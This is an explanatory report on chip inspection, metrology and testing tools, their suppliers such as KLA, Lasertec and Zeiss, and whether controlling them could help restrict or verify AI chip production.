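# Chip inspection and metrology tools as levers for AI compute governance

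## How chip factories find defects, and why that interests AI governance

Process control is the inspection and measurement that a chip factory does during production to keep defects and errors within limits. A modern processor goes through hundreds of manufacturing steps, and a stray particle or slight misalignment at any one of them can ruin a chip weeks before anyone switches it on. Factories therefore buy machines solely for inspection and measurement. Some search for defects on silicon wafers, packaged chips and the plates that carry a chip's pattern. Others measure whether lines, films and layers are the right size and in the right place. A small number of companies sell these machines, including KLA in the United States and Lasertec in Japan.

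People who work on AI policy are interested in chipmaking equipment because the most capable AI systems need very large numbers of advanced chips, which few factories can make. A government that wanted to limit a rival's supply of AI chips, or to check that a rival was keeping a promise to limit its own supply, could start with the machines those factories need. Whether inspection and measurement tools would serve either purpose depends on what they do in the factory.

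### From design to packaged chip

Engineers first lay out the circuit and verify it in software. A mask shop then writes the pattern of each layer onto a plate called a photomask (also called a mask or reticle). A lithography scanner prints the pattern onto a wafer, a polished silicon disc that is 300 mm across in advanced factories, by shining light through the mask onto a light-sensitive coating. The scanner then moves the wafer and exposes the next patch, until copies of the chip cover the wafer. Many scanners use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, with a wavelength of 193 nm in the most advanced of them. The finest layers of the newest chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nm.

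Inspection starts before the scanner exposes any wafers. A flaw on the mask prints at every exposure, so mask shops inspect the blank plate and then the patterned mask, and chip factories inspect masks again on arrival. KLA's *2025 Letter to Stockholders* (2025) describes tools for both mask shops and chip factories.

The factory then repeats a cycle of steps: it deposits a thin film on the wafer, prints a pattern on it, etches away the unwanted parts, and heats or polishes the surface. *A Literature Review on Sampling Techniques in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Nduhura-Munga, Rodriguez-Verjan and colleagues, 2013) puts the total at more than 700 processing steps over more than two months. Along the way, the factory does four distinct kinds of checking.

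*Inspection* is the search for defects. *An Update on In-Line Wafer Inspection Technology* (Dillinger, 2022) reports a talk by two Intel engineers that shows the difficulty. Their target was roughly five to ten defects on an entire 300 mm wafer, with 10 nm as the critical size. Factories usually use an optical tool, which scans the wafer with light, records what reflects or scatters, and subtracts the image of one chip from the image of its neighbour. Any remaining difference may be a defect. A flaw that repeats identically on both chips can cancel out, which is another reason to catch mask defects on the mask.

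*Defect review* follows inspection. The optical scan produces a list of suspect locations, some of them false alarms. An electron microscope then images a selection of these locations at much higher magnification, and engineers sort what they see into categories such as particles, broken lines and bridges between lines.

*Metrology* is the measurement of a feature's size, thickness, shape or alignment. A clean wafer can still be useless if every line on it is too wide, or if one layer sits a few nanometres off the layer below.

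*Testing* is electrical and comes after all the layers are in place. Probes check whether each chip on the wafer works. A saw then cuts the wafer into individual chips, the working ones go into packages, and each package goes through a final test.

For AI chips, this last stage is long and expensive. The product sold as an AI chip is an assembly of one or more logic chips, which do the calculating, next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Most use CoWoS, a packaging method from TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that wafer testing and cutting take one to four weeks, and that packaging, final assembly and testing then take about eight weeks. Failed packaging can ruin a good logic chip and the memory attached to it, so packaging plants now inspect far more than they used to. KLA alone expected over $925 million in revenue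 from advanced packaging in 2025.

A factory with no inspection or metrology tools could still test its chips and sell the ones that passed. But when one of the several hundred manufacturing steps went wrong, the factory would have no way to identify that step before another month's wafers had gone through it.

### Why factories check only a sample

Chip factories don't inspect every wafer at every step. The Intel engineers in Dillinger's account aimed for one hour of running time per inspected wafer. At that rate, a factory that starts 25,000 wafers a month would need about 34 tools running day and night to inspect each wafer once, and more than 300 to inspect each wafer at ten steps.

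Electron beams resolve much smaller defects than light does, but they are too slow to scan large areas. Dillinger gives about 20 billion pixels a second for an optical tool with 100 nm pixels, and 20 million a second for an electron microscope with 1 nm pixels. At those rates, scanning alone for a whole wafer would take about six minutes with the optical tool and more than a century with the electron microscope. Factories therefore use electron beams on small, chosen areas and search large areas with optical tools.

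Inspection also delays the wafer. Nduhura-Munga and colleagues point out that even checking everything would not guarantee quality, because inspection makes mistakes at a rate that can come close to the share of defective items it should catch.

The factory measures only certain lots. A lot is a batch of wafers, usually 25, that travels together. If the factory measures one lot in five, a fault can affect at most about five lots before someone sees it. According to Nduhura-Munga and colleagues, factories measure many lots when a product is new, fewer as output ramps up, and far fewer near the end of the product's life. They also describe a scheme at TSMC that let lots skip defect inspection when the inspection tools became too busy.

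The amount of inspection also depends on the customer. *Process Watch*, a column by KLA staff in Semiconductor Digest, reported that car chips went through 1.5 to 2 times as many defect inspection steps as other chips made at the same feature size in the same factories. According to Applied Materials' *It's time for a new playbook for finding and correcting defects*, engineers inspect at fewer steps than they would like, to hold down costs. Both companies sell inspection tools, so they benefit when factories inspect more. Still, it seems fairly clear that factories can choose, within limits, how much to inspect, and that a factory short of tools has some room to stretch the ones it has.

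### From measurements to corrections

Results are useful only if they change what the factory does next. The most common case is an excursion, a period in which a machine drifts out of its normal range and starts damaging wafers. Price and Sutherland's *The most expensive defect* compares a factory that notices the drift at the step where it happens with one that learns of it at final electrical test. If a wafer spends 60 days in production, the second factory can easily lose more than 20 days before it finds the problem. The paper considers a fault that spoils a quarter of the output in a factory starting 25,000 wafers a month, and estimates that finding it a month later, rather than within about a day, would cost $21 million.

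Price and Sutherland worked for KLA, so their example is not neutral. But the arithmetic is easy to check, and it implies a cost of only about $3,400 per scrapped wafer. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC charges around $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer today. Some of that is profit, but the same problem on AI chips would clearly cost much more. Price and Sutherland add that small losses that go unnoticed across thousands or tens of thousands of wafers usually cost more than dramatic failures, which engineers spot quickly.

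Factories also use measurements to make routine corrections, as Price, Sutherland and Sherman describe. A factory can measure a wafer's shape after etching and polishing, then send the data back to improve those steps and forward to the scanner, which adjusts the next exposure to fit the distorted wafer. It can also send the scanner data on errors in the mask. Process control therefore helps an advanced factory print accurately as well as catch bad wafers.

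### Yield and chip size

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. The simplest formula for it is the Poisson model, which IEEE's *Integrated circuit yield* sets out as follows:

Y = exp(−A × D)

Y is the yield, A is the area of one chip in square centimetres, and D is the defect density, the average number of chip-killing defects per square centimetre of wafer. A × D is then the average number of such defects per chip. If they land at random and independently, exp(−A × D) is the probability that a chip has no chip-killing defects.

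Because area sits in the exponent, yield falls quickly as chips get larger. Doubling the area squares the yield, so a defect density that lets 80% of small chips survive lets 64% survive at twice the size and only about 17% at eight times the size. AI chips are large enough for this to matter a lot. Cerebras, a maker of AI processors, gives 814 mm² for a chip like Nvidia's H100, close to the largest area a scanner can print in one exposure. A designer can reduce the chip's area, but the factory can only reduce the defect density, and it uses inspection to learn where the defects come from.

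Defects tend to cluster, for example near the wafer's edge or where a dirty machine has contaminated it. Several may hit the same chip and spare its neighbours, so the Poisson formula underestimates yield. A common correction is the negative binomial model, Y = (1 + A × D/α)^(−α), which *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) uses. A smaller α means tighter clusters, and as α grows the formula approaches the Poisson one. Neither formula accounts for chips that have no defects but run too slowly because their lines or films vary too much. Metrology addresses that loss more than inspection does.

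A second reason the simple formula overstates the damage is that chip companies sell imperfect chips. *Brief Intel 18A Yield Note*, by irrationalanalysis, explains that they can disable the faulty parts, typically processor cores, or sell the chip at a lower clock speed. The H100 design has 144 cores of about 6 mm² each, and Cerebras reckons that a wafer of 72 such chips carries about 59 defects at the density reported for TSMC's 5 nm process. Those defects could ruin as many as 59 of the 72 chips if each ruined a whole chip, but only around 360 mm² of silicon, well under 1% of the total, if each ruined a single core. The actual loss is somewhere in between, because a defect in circuitry with no spare copy still ruins the chip, and buyers will accept only so many dead cores. Cerebras also has an interest in arguing for fault tolerance, since its own chip is the size of a whole wafer and especially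 needs it. Still, a factory with worse process control may lose fewer saleable AI chips than the formula suggests, and sell more slow ones.

### Restricting production and verifying it

Compute governance is the attempt to steer, limit or monitor AI development through the hardware it runs on. Hardware is an attractive place to intervene because chips are physical objects made in a handful of factories. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to hunting for secret data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is so narrow. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that tracking new chips as they leave the factory looks considerably easier than finding chips that companies have already sold and scattered.

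A government could use control over a chipmaking tool in two ways. It could restrict production by denying a factory the tool, its spare parts, or its repair engineers, so that the factory makes fewer or worse chips. Or it could use the tool for production verification, which means checking how many chips of each kind a factory makes. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists limits on access to critical equipment separately from site visits that would confirm compliance with, for example, a cap on output.

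Restriction needs no cooperation from the target, only agreement among the countries that supply the tool, and it fails if the target can find a substitute or manage without. Verification usually needs the factory's consent, or at least access to it, and it fails if the factory can falsify what the tool records. A tool could therefore be poor for one purpose and good for the other. In practice, the two also depend on each other. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that US export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment assume it is possible to confirm who ends up using the goods, but do not themselves provide a way to do so.

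Most attention so far has gone to lithography. Barnett's examples of concentrated supply are EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory, and US controls already extend to the EUV scanners of the Dutch company ASML. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) is unusual in placing inspection and metrology tools in the same top tier as EUV scanners. Controlling inspection tools as well as scanners might add very little if a country without EUV is already unable to advance, or if its factories can get by with old tools and lower yields. It might add a lot if the country makes up for the lack of EUV by printing each fine layer in several DUV exposures, since every extra exposure brings more steps to inspect and another alignment to measure. The tools may be less useful for verification because, although they collect a great deal of information about what happens in a factory, they collect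 it only from the wafers that somebody chose to put in them.

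## Who makes the tools that inspect photomasks

A particle that lands on a wafer usually ruins one chip, while a mask defect recurs at every exposure until someone finds it. The damage depends on the size of the chip. The scanner shrinks the mask's pattern fourfold in each direction and prints a patch of at most 26 by 33 mm. About eight chips of 100 mm² fit into that patch, so a fatal mask defect ruins one chip in eight. An AI chip of around 800 mm² nearly fills the patch, so the same defect can ruin every chip made with that mask. KLA warns buyers of its mask tools that "even a single defect can cause catastrophic yield loss". The damage is smaller if the defect falls in a processor core that the company can disable, but then every chip has one fewer spare core.

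Large chips also make mask defects harder to find. When a mask holds only one chip, the tool has no neighbouring copy to compare it with, so it compares its image of the mask with the design file instead. Engineers call this die-to-database inspection (a die is one chip on a mask or wafer). It is difficult because the software must predict how a correct pattern would look through the tool's optics, and any error in the prediction looks like a defect.

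### How an EUV mask hides a defect

A mask for DUV lithography is a quartz plate with a patterned chromium film, and light shines through the gaps. Almost every material absorbs EUV light, so an EUV mask has to be a mirror. It has 40 or more pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers, each pair about 7 nm thick, on a base that barely expands when heated. That thickness is roughly half the EUV wavelength, so the weak reflections from all the pairs add up to a strong one. A patterned layer on top absorbs light where the mask should be dark.

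A bump or pit underneath or inside an EUV mask's mirror, called a phase defect, bends the mirror layers above it. Light reflecting there travels a slightly different distance from the light around it and comes back out of step, which can print a flaw on the chip. A pit 1 nm deep lengthens the light's path by about 2 nm, down and back, which is 15% of the EUV wavelength but only 1% of the 193 nm wavelength that DUV tools use.

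DUV light also fades quickly inside the multilayer, so its reflection reveals little about what lies below the surface. In *Actinic patterned mask defect inspection for EUV lithography* (2019), Miyai, Kohyama and colleagues reported that a phase defect 200 nm wide and 2 nm high showed up clearly under EUV light but not under DUV light. They work for Lasertec, which makes both tools they compared. They liken inspecting an EUV mask at 193 nm to inspecting a DUV mask with infrared light.

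The remedy is actinic inspection, which means inspecting a mask with light of the wavelength that will print it.

### Blank inspection

An EUV mask starts as a blank, a plate with a mirror coating but no pattern. *EUV mask technologies* (2024), an industry survey that draws on written answers from managers at seven suppliers, names only two companies that make blanks good enough for mass production, the Japanese firms AGC and Hoya.

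The tool that finds phase defects in blanks is Lasertec's ABICS. It shines EUV light from a xenon plasma on the blank and collects only the scattered light. Defects appear bright against a dark background, so the tool can search quickly with a weak light source. Miyai and colleagues put the inspection time at 45 minutes per blank.

A defect buried in the mirror is hard to remove, but the mask shop can shift the whole pattern so that the absorber covers the defect and makes it harmless. To do this, the shop needs to know the defect's exact position. Lasertec (2024) redesigned the optics of its latest model, the ABICS E320, to locate defects more accurately and detect smaller phase defects. Blank makers will have to control those smaller defects for high-NA scanners, the newest EUV machines, which print finer lines because their optics collect light over a wider range of angles.

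The evidence that Lasertec is the sole source of actinic blank inspection is fairly good, although much of it comes from Lasertec. Miyai and colleagues wrote that all EUV blank suppliers used Lasertec's tool, and Lasertec (2025) calls its blank inspection systems the de facto industry standard. KLA's catalogue is better evidence, because KLA would have every reason to advertise a competing tool. The only blank inspection tool it lists is FlashScan, which scans optical and EUV blanks with a laser and detects scattered light. According to Nelson's *KLA-Tencor debuts FlashScan for inspection of optical and EUV reticle blanks*, KLA promised at launch that FlashScan would catch the full range of defect types. KLA now gives pinholes and particles as examples, and FlashScan's laser, like other sources of longer-wavelength light, has difficulty detecting phase defects. Lasertec also sells a conventional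 optical tool for blanks, MAGICS, and released a new version, the M9750, in its 2026 financial year.

### Patterned-mask inspection

The mask shop writes the pattern with electron beams, etches the absorber, and inspects the result. Lasertec introduced its tool for this inspection, ACTIS, in 2019 as the first actinic inspection system for patterned EUV masks. It forms a magnified image of the mask in EUV light and compares that image with another chip on the mask or with the design file.

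The tool was hard to build for much the same reasons that EUV scanners are. Air absorbs EUV light, so the inspection takes place in a vacuum. Lenses absorb it too, so the optics are extremely smooth mirrors, which Lasertec developed with Nikon over more than 20 years. The light source, a tin plasma, has to be very bright over a very small spot.

Chipmakers want to catch any mask defect that changes the width of a printed feature by 10% or more. Miyai and colleagues tested the first ACTIS on a pattern of holes 80 nm across on the mask, which print at 20 nm. It detected flaws smaller than 20 nm, whose effect on the wafer they estimated at slightly less than 10%. *EUV mask technologies* summarises later work with Lasertec in which Cheolki Min reported image performance 4.7 times better than with DUV inspection. Lasertec's *ACTIS A300 Series* is the current model for mask shops and handles masks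 for both high-NA and existing EUV scanners.

KLA has taken three approaches to the same problem:

- **DUV light.** The Teron 6xx series inspects both DUV and EUV masks. KLA began developing it around 2010, and the newest model is the Teron 647eS2.
- **Electron beams.** The 8xx tool splits the work among several electron-beam columns. Rohilla, Aupperle and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-column e-beam inspection system for advanced EUV reticles*, report that KLA had shipped multiple systems to leading mask shops.
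- **EUV light.** The 7xx tool would compete with ACTIS directly. KLA's customers were still waiting for it in 2024, according to *EUV mask technologies*.

KLA lists neither the 8xx nor the 7xx among the mask products in its annual report for fiscal 2025 or on its current product page. This is weak evidence that the EUV tool does not exist yet, because KLA has shipped the electron-beam tool and doesn't list that one either. It seems safe to conclude only that Lasertec was the sole supplier of actinic patterned-mask inspection in 2024 and that no public sign of a second supplier has appeared since.

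Fortune (2024) credits Lasertec with a "near-monopoly" in inspection systems for EUV-based production. This is accurate for inspection with EUV light, but too strong if it means all inspection of EUV masks, because the same mask shops also buy from KLA. *EUV mask technologies* counts only eight EUV mask shops in the world, so a few customers can change Lasertec's orders substantially. In Lasertec's *Business Report* (2026), orders rise from 105 billion yen in one financial year to 238 billion in the next.

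### What the alternatives miss

Chipmakers began selling EUV chips before they could buy an ACTIS. Samsung announced the first commercial ones in 2018, and Lasertec released the tool a year later. Miyai and colleagues say that the industry managed in the meantime by extending the use of its existing mask inspection tools and wafer inspection. So actinic inspection of patterned masks was not strictly necessary for the first generation of EUV chips. The case that actinic inspection of blanks was necessary is stronger, because the first ABICS for mass production came out in 2017, before those chips.

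*DUV optical inspection* is the easiest substitute, because mask shops already own the tools. It misses phase defects, for the reasons above, and struggles with fine patterns. Miyai and colleagues cite evaluations that found too little contrast at the 5 nm generation, where lines on the mask are about 80 nm wide. They also report that Lasertec's own DUV tool could detect 40 nm absorber defects on masks for the 7 nm generation. These results date from 2019 and come from Lasertec, which was then launching a more capable product. KLA has since added better optics and deep-learning software to Teron, and it says that work with customers has validated the tool on EUV masks for advanced nodes. The software can recover faint signals from the pattern, but it can do little about a defect that reflects almost no DUV signal.

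*Electron-beam inspection* resolves the pattern better than any optical tool, but it is slow. Because it images the surface, it is also poor at finding defects inside the mirror. The patterned area of a full mask is about 104 by 132 mm, or about 140 trillion pixels at one pixel every 10 nm. At the 20 million pixels a second that Dillinger gives for an electron microscope, a single beam would need about 80 days, and a hundred such beams would need 19 hours. This is why KLA went to multiple columns. Rohilla and colleagues say the new design overcomes the speed gap with optical tools, though their abstract gives no inspection time.

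*Printing a test wafer* avoids the wavelength problem. The factory exposes a wafer through the mask in a real EUV scanner, then inspects the wafer for flaws that repeat in every patch. Phase defects show up this way, but they are hard to find because the pattern is four times smaller on the wafer than on the mask and the wafer has random defects of its own. Miyai and colleagues call it extremely challenging to find and classify defects that change a feature's width by only 10%. The method also takes up time on a scanner that costs at least $200 million, according to Fortune, and a mask shop without a scanner can't use it.

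Pellicles complicate the choice of inspection tool. A pellicle is a thin film that sits in front of the mask and keeps particles off the pattern. The silicon EUV pellicles that Miyai and colleagues describe are less than 50 nm thick and block both DUV light and low-energy electrons. Visible light gets through, but its wavelength is too long to resolve the defects that matter. Once such a pellicle is on, a factory can check the mask with EUV light, print a test wafer, or take the pellicle off. *EUV mask technologies* notes that pellicles slow the scanner down and sometimes rupture inside it, so a factory may also choose to work without them and accept more particles on the mask.

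None of these methods fully replaces actinic inspection. A mask shop that combined them all could probably still make usable EUV masks, but more slowly and with more defective ones passing inspection.

### Review and repair

Some of the suspect spots on a mask would never print, so the mask shop checks each one again with a tool that imitates the scanner. The German optics company Zeiss calls its version AIMS, for aerial image measurement system, after the pattern of light that would fall on the wafer. AIMS lights a small area of the mask with the scanner's wavelength and angles, then magnifies the image onto a camera instead of shrinking it onto a wafer. Engineers can then measure how much wider or narrower a line would print, and whether the error gets worse when the scanner is slightly out of focus.

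ZEISS has made mask review tools since the 1990s and offers them for 248 nm and 193 nm masks as well as EUV masks. In a press release, ZEISS (2025) says that its new EUV model, AIMS EUV 3.0, triples the number of masks a customer can process, covers both high-NA and existing EUV scanners, and is running at two chipmakers. The trade publication Silicon Semiconductor has since reported further installations.

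Zeiss looks like the sole supplier of EUV tools that show how a mask defect will print. In *AIMS® EUV 3.0*, Krannich, Capelli and colleagues (2023) call its system "a unique piece of the EUV mask infrastructure", but they are Zeiss staff describing their own product. Independently, *EUV mask technologies* names no other supplier for this step, although it names an average of 2.4 suppliers per step of EUV mask making. The nearest substitute is probably Lasertec's ACTIS, which Miyai and colleagues describe as an inspection and review system. ACTIS also images masks with EUV light, but engineers would have to infer from those images how a defect prints, whereas AIMS copies the scanner's light settings. The other fallback is again to print a test wafer.

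If the defect would print, the shop tries to repair it. Zeiss's repair tool, MeRiT, points an electron beam at the spot and feeds in a gas, which either deposits missing absorber or etches away the excess. For a phase defect, the shop can trim the absorber nearby so that the printed line comes out at about the right width. The mask then goes back to AIMS, because the repair itself can be faulty. Perlitz (2016), a set of slides from Zeiss, includes an example of a repair that deposited too much material.

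Zeiss has less control over mask repair. Electron-beam repair works on DUV masks as well as EUV ones, and other companies sell tools that use different methods. Bruker in the United States, for example, makes machines that scrape away excess material with a fine probe. But a mask shop with a rival's repair tool would still want Zeiss's AIMS to confirm that an EUV repair had worked.

### Re-inspection in the factory

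Even a good mask picks up particles during shipping, handling and exposure, so chip factories inspect masks when they arrive and again at intervals during production.

Lasertec and KLA compete most closely in tools that inspect masks at chip factories. Lasertec (2025) released the ACTIS A200HiT for factories, which inspects masks three times as fast as the company's 2019 model. The company says the tool is sensitive enough to find every printable defect likely to occur in a factory, a narrower range than a mask shop must check for. KLA's equivalent is the Teron SL series, whose newest model, the SL670e XP2, uses DUV light to inspect both EUV and DUV masks. DUV light can't detect phase defects, but this matters less in a factory because the blank maker should already have found them, and the defects added in the factory are mostly dirt on the surface. A factory that uses DUV-blocking pellicles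 has a much stronger reason to choose Lasertec.

KLA also sells a tool, Agera, for the test-wafer method. It is a version of KLA's optical wafer inspection system, tuned to find flaws that repeat from patch to patch. KLA markets it as a complement to direct mask inspection.

Mask inspection for older chips is more competitive. KLA offers the X5.x series for DUV masks in chip factories and TeraScan for mask shops. Lasertec offers the MATRICS series, including the X712, a new model for designs of 90 to 250 nm and above that can inspect a mask in 22 minutes. These are the mask inspection tools that matter to a country that has DUV scanners but no EUV scanners.

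The table follows the order in which a mask meets the tools. The country is the main supplier's, with the rival's in brackets.

| Tool | Supplier | Nearest rival | Home country | EUV masks only? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actinic blank inspection (ABICS) | Lasertec | KLA FlashScan, which uses a laser and is weak on phase defects | Japan (US) | Yes |
| Laser blank inspection (FlashScan) | KLA | Lasertec MAGICS | US (Japan) | No |
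| Actinic patterned-mask inspection (ACTIS A300) | Lasertec | KLA Teron 6xx and electron-beam 8xx; KLA's EUV-light 7xx was unfinished in 2024 | Japan (US) | Yes |
| DUV patterned-mask inspection (Teron 6xx) | KLA | Lasertec MATRICS | US (Japan) | No |
| Electron-beam patterned-mask inspection (8xx) | KLA | Lasertec ACTIS | US (Japan) | Built for EUV masks |
| Review of how a defect prints (AIMS EUV) | Zeiss | No direct one known; Lasertec ACTIS images or test wafers in part | Germany (Japan) | Yes, but Zeiss sells other AIMS models for DUV masks |
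| Mask repair (MeRiT) | Zeiss | Bruker | Germany (US) | No |
| Actinic re-inspection in the factory (ACTIS A200HiT) | Lasertec | KLA Teron SL670e XP2 | Japan (US) | Yes |
| DUV re-inspection in the factory (Teron SL, X5.x) | KLA | Lasertec MATRICS | US (Japan) | No |

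## Who makes the tools that inspect and measure wafers and packaged chips

KLA earns far more from wafer inspection than from mask inspection. Sectally's investor profile *KLAC · KLA Corporation* puts KLA's revenue in the March 2026 quarter at $1.74 billion from wafer inspection and $532 million from "patterning", a category that covers mask inspection and much of metrology. The profile also calls KLA a monopolist, a label that fits some kinds of tool much better than others. KLA has few serious rivals in optical wafer inspection, but it shares the market for alignment measurement with ASML and doesn't sell the electron microscopes that factories use to measure line width.

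### Optical inspection of patterned wafers

The most sensitive optical inspection tools, such as KLA's 39xx series, focus a laser on a gas to create a plasma that emits a broad range of wavelengths. Materials reflect some wavelengths better than others, so an engineer can choose those that make a particular defect stand out from the layer around it. KLA's faster tools, Puma and Voyager, sweep a laser spot over the wafer and collect the light that scatters away from the main reflection. This makes particles show up brightly, but a faint flaw in a dense pattern is easier to miss.

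More sensitive scans take longer because they use smaller pixels. Halving the width of a pixel quadruples the number of pixels, so a six-minute scan with 100 nm pixels takes 24 minutes with 50 nm pixels.

It also causes false alarms. At 100 nm per pixel, a wafer has about 7 trillion pixels. If the software wrongly flagged one in a billion, it would report about 7,000 false defects, compared with the five to ten real ones Intel's engineers wanted to find. Engineers therefore set the tool to ignore small differences, which makes it miss some real defects. They have to find the right wavelength, pixel size and threshold separately for each layer of each product.

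Applied Materials, also American, is KLA's main challenger here, with a line of tools called Enlight. Hitachi High-Tech in Japan makes laser-scanning tools. In KLA's *Q4 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), an analyst asked chief executive Rick Wallace why process control is hard to copy. He said that many companies, in China and elsewhere, had tried to enter the business, and he credited KLA's lead to the way it combines technologies and works with customers. Quartr's *KLA (KLAC) Investor Day 2026 summary* (2026) adds that KLA has more than 1,600 applications engineers, who help customers set up and tune the tools. Wallace has an interest in describing his company's lead as hard to copy, but his explanation is plausible, because a rival with equally good optics would still have to work out the settings for hundreds of layers.

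### Bare-wafer inspection

Wafer makers inspect polished wafers before they sell them. Chip factories also run bare wafers through their etching and deposition machines, then count the particles each machine added.

An unpatterned wafer has no pattern to subtract, so the tool can shine a laser on the spinning wafer and look for scattered light. Small particles scatter very little of it. For a particle much smaller than the wavelength, the scattered light is proportional to d⁶/λ⁴, where d is the particle's diameter and λ is the wavelength. A 20 nm particle scatters only 1/64 as much light as a 40 nm one. Moving from a 355 nm laser to a 266 nm laser roughly triples the signal. Spinning the wafer more slowly also gives each spot more light, but the tool then inspects fewer wafers an hour. Beyond a certain point, slowing down helps little because the wafer's own roughness scatters light too.

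KLA's Surfscan is the leading product, and Hitachi High-Tech is the established rival. Chip factories, wafer makers and companies that build other chipmaking machines all buy these tools, so KLA's influence extends beyond chipmakers.

### Electron-beam inspection and review

Electron beams can find broken electrical connections that optical inspection misses, including breaks deep under the wafer's surface. As the beam scans the wafer, the surface picks up electric charge. A metal contact that connects properly to the silicon below drains the charge, while a broken one holds it, so the two differ in brightness in the image. This method, called voltage contrast, is especially useful for memory chips and for transistors with buried connections.

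Electron-beam inspection is slow. ASML sells inspection tools with up to 25 beams, but even these would take more than four years to scan a whole wafer with 1 nm pixels. Factories inspect only small areas, and can save more time by scanning just the contacts that matter within them. Defect review is faster because the microscope images only suspect locations.

Competition is stronger in electron-beam tools than in optical inspection. Applied Materials, KLA, Hitachi High-Tech and ASML all sell them. In December 2022 Applied called itself the process control industry's largest supplier of electron-beam systems, with a share of over 50%. Robert Castellano, who runs a market research firm that sells reports on the subject, argued in *Applied Materials Lost Share Across Key Semiconductor Equipment Markets in 2025* (2026) that this claim was selective because optical inspection was gaining ground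 while Applied's position declined. Both claims can be true, since Applied may well lead in electron-beam tools, but a factory that buys only those tools can't search whole wafers for defects.

### Measuring line width

Factories measure the width of printed lines with a critical dimension scanning electron microscope (CD-SEM). Its beam sweeps across a line and knocks electrons out of the surface. More electrons escape at the edges, so each edge appears as a bright peak, and the distance between the peaks is the line's width.

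One sweep of the beam gives a noisy measurement, so the tool averages many sweeps. But the beam shrinks the light-sensitive coating it measures, so extra sweeps also change the line. The tool views the wafer from directly above, so it is poor at measuring depth or an undercut. It measures the actual circuit rather than a test pattern, but it can cover only a small sample of a wafer's billions of lines.

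Hitachi High-Tech has long led the CD-SEM market, with Applied Materials second. KLA's 2025 annual report lists optical and X-ray tools for measuring shapes among its metrology products, but no CD-SEM. Japan, where Hitachi High-Tech is based, is therefore the most important country for this measurement.

### Measuring alignment between layers

Overlay is the error in position between one layer and the layer beneath it. The older way to measure it is to print a mark in each layer, photograph both, and compare their centres. The newer way uses diffraction from a small set of parallel lines printed in the lower layer and another set printed directly above it. The two sets send equal amounts of light to the left and right when they line up exactly, but one side becomes brighter when the upper set is slightly off.

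For small errors, the difference in brightness is A = K × (shift), where K depends on the films in between and is usually unknown. To get rid of K, the factory prints two targets with deliberate shifts of +d and −d. If the true overlay error is ε, then A₊ = K(ε + d) and A₋ = K(ε − d), which gives

ε = d × (A₊ + A₋) / (A₊ − A₋)

If d is 20 nm and the two differences are 1.1 and −0.9 units, the overlay error is 20 × 0.2/2.0, or 2 nm.

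Each measurement is quick, so factories can measure many targets per wafer. More targets give a better map for correcting the next exposure, but measuring them takes longer. The targets usually sit in the strips between chips, where the saw will later cut. Their error can differ from that of the circuit. An electron microscope can check the circuit directly, but much more slowly.

KLA and ASML are the main suppliers of tools that measure overlay, which is how well a chip's layers line up. KLA sells the Archer line, which photographs marks on the wafer, and the ATL line, which uses diffraction. ASML's YieldStar also uses diffraction, and ASML has an advantage because it makes the scanners that use the corrections from these measurements. A factory that lost access to KLA could turn to ASML for overlay tools, but one that lost access to both would have trouble replacing them.

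### Measuring films and shapes

A tool measures the thickness of a transparent film by reflecting polarised light off the wafer. Light reflected from the top and bottom of the film interferes, and the thickness can be calculated from the change in polarisation at each wavelength. The same approach can measure the shape of tiny repeated structures, such as rows of transistors. The tool records the reflected spectrum, and software searches for the modelled shape that best reproduces it.

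Optical measurement takes seconds per location and leaves the wafer undamaged, but it is indirect. Two different shapes can produce almost the same spectrum, so engineers must build a model for each structure and check it against slower methods, such as cutting a wafer open. X-rays can penetrate deep into memory structures that visible light barely reaches, but the measurement usually takes longer because most of the X-rays pass straight through.

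KLA has products for all of these jobs, but it has competitors. Onto Innovation in the United States and Nova in Israel specialise in measuring films and shapes. Nova also makes small metrology units that fit inside other companies' polishing machines and measure each wafer as it passes through. Bruker in the United States and Rigaku in Japan sell X-ray tools. Buyers perhaps have more alternatives to KLA for these tools than for any other wafer tools.

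### Packaging and high-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips with vertical copper connections running through the silicon. Thousands of solder bumps join each chip to the next, and one that is missing or too short to touch can ruin the whole stack. If each layer of a 12-chip stack has a 99% chance of being good and well bonded, the stack has about an 89% chance (0.99¹²), and a 16-chip stack has about an 85% chance. The chance that every stack is good falls further when several go into one package.

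Before a chip package is assembled, optical tools look for cracks and particles and measure the height of every bump. Most of these features are micrometres across, so the tools can use much larger pixels than wafer inspection tools, though measuring height takes longer than taking a flat picture. Assembly hides the joints, but infrared light passes through silicon, so infrared tools can check whether two bonded chips line up. KLA lists an infrared version of its Archer tool for this purpose. Factories find gaps between bonded layers with ultrasound or X-rays, which are slower and give less sharp images.

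The newest stacks will make this harder. In hybrid bonding, copper pads on two chips join directly without solder, and a single particle can hold the surfaces apart over an area many times wider than itself. Packaging plants that adopt hybrid bonding need to be nearly as clean as chip factories and need similar inspection tools.

KLA came late to packaging inspection, where Camtek, in Israel, and Onto were already strong, but it has caught up quickly. According to Belcourt, an investment analysis site, process control rose from about 1% of spending on advanced packaging equipment in 2021 to about 6% in 2025, and KLA had close to half of that 6%. Wallace said, according to MarketBeat, that KLA ranked first in 2025 in process control for advanced wafer-level packaging, the kind that most resembles chipmaking. KLA expected about $1.1 billion in 2026 from process control systems for packaging,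 an increase of more than 70%. That implies about $650 million in 2025, much less than the $925 million it had forecast for packaging, which probably also included its deposition and etching machines. Even with close to half the market, KLA can't cut off packaging plants by itself while Camtek and Onto sell to them.

### Electrical test

For the first electrical test, a set of fine needles, called a probe card, touches the contacts of a chip still on the wafer. A machine called a tester then feeds in signals, compares the output with the correct answer, and measures power use and speed. After packaging, the chip connects to the tester through a socket instead.

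Longer tests catch more faults but tie up an expensive machine. AI chips need long tests because they have tens of billions of transistors, and because a faulty chip that gets through can waste several good memory stacks in the same package. Chip designers help by adding circuits that test parts of the chip from inside.

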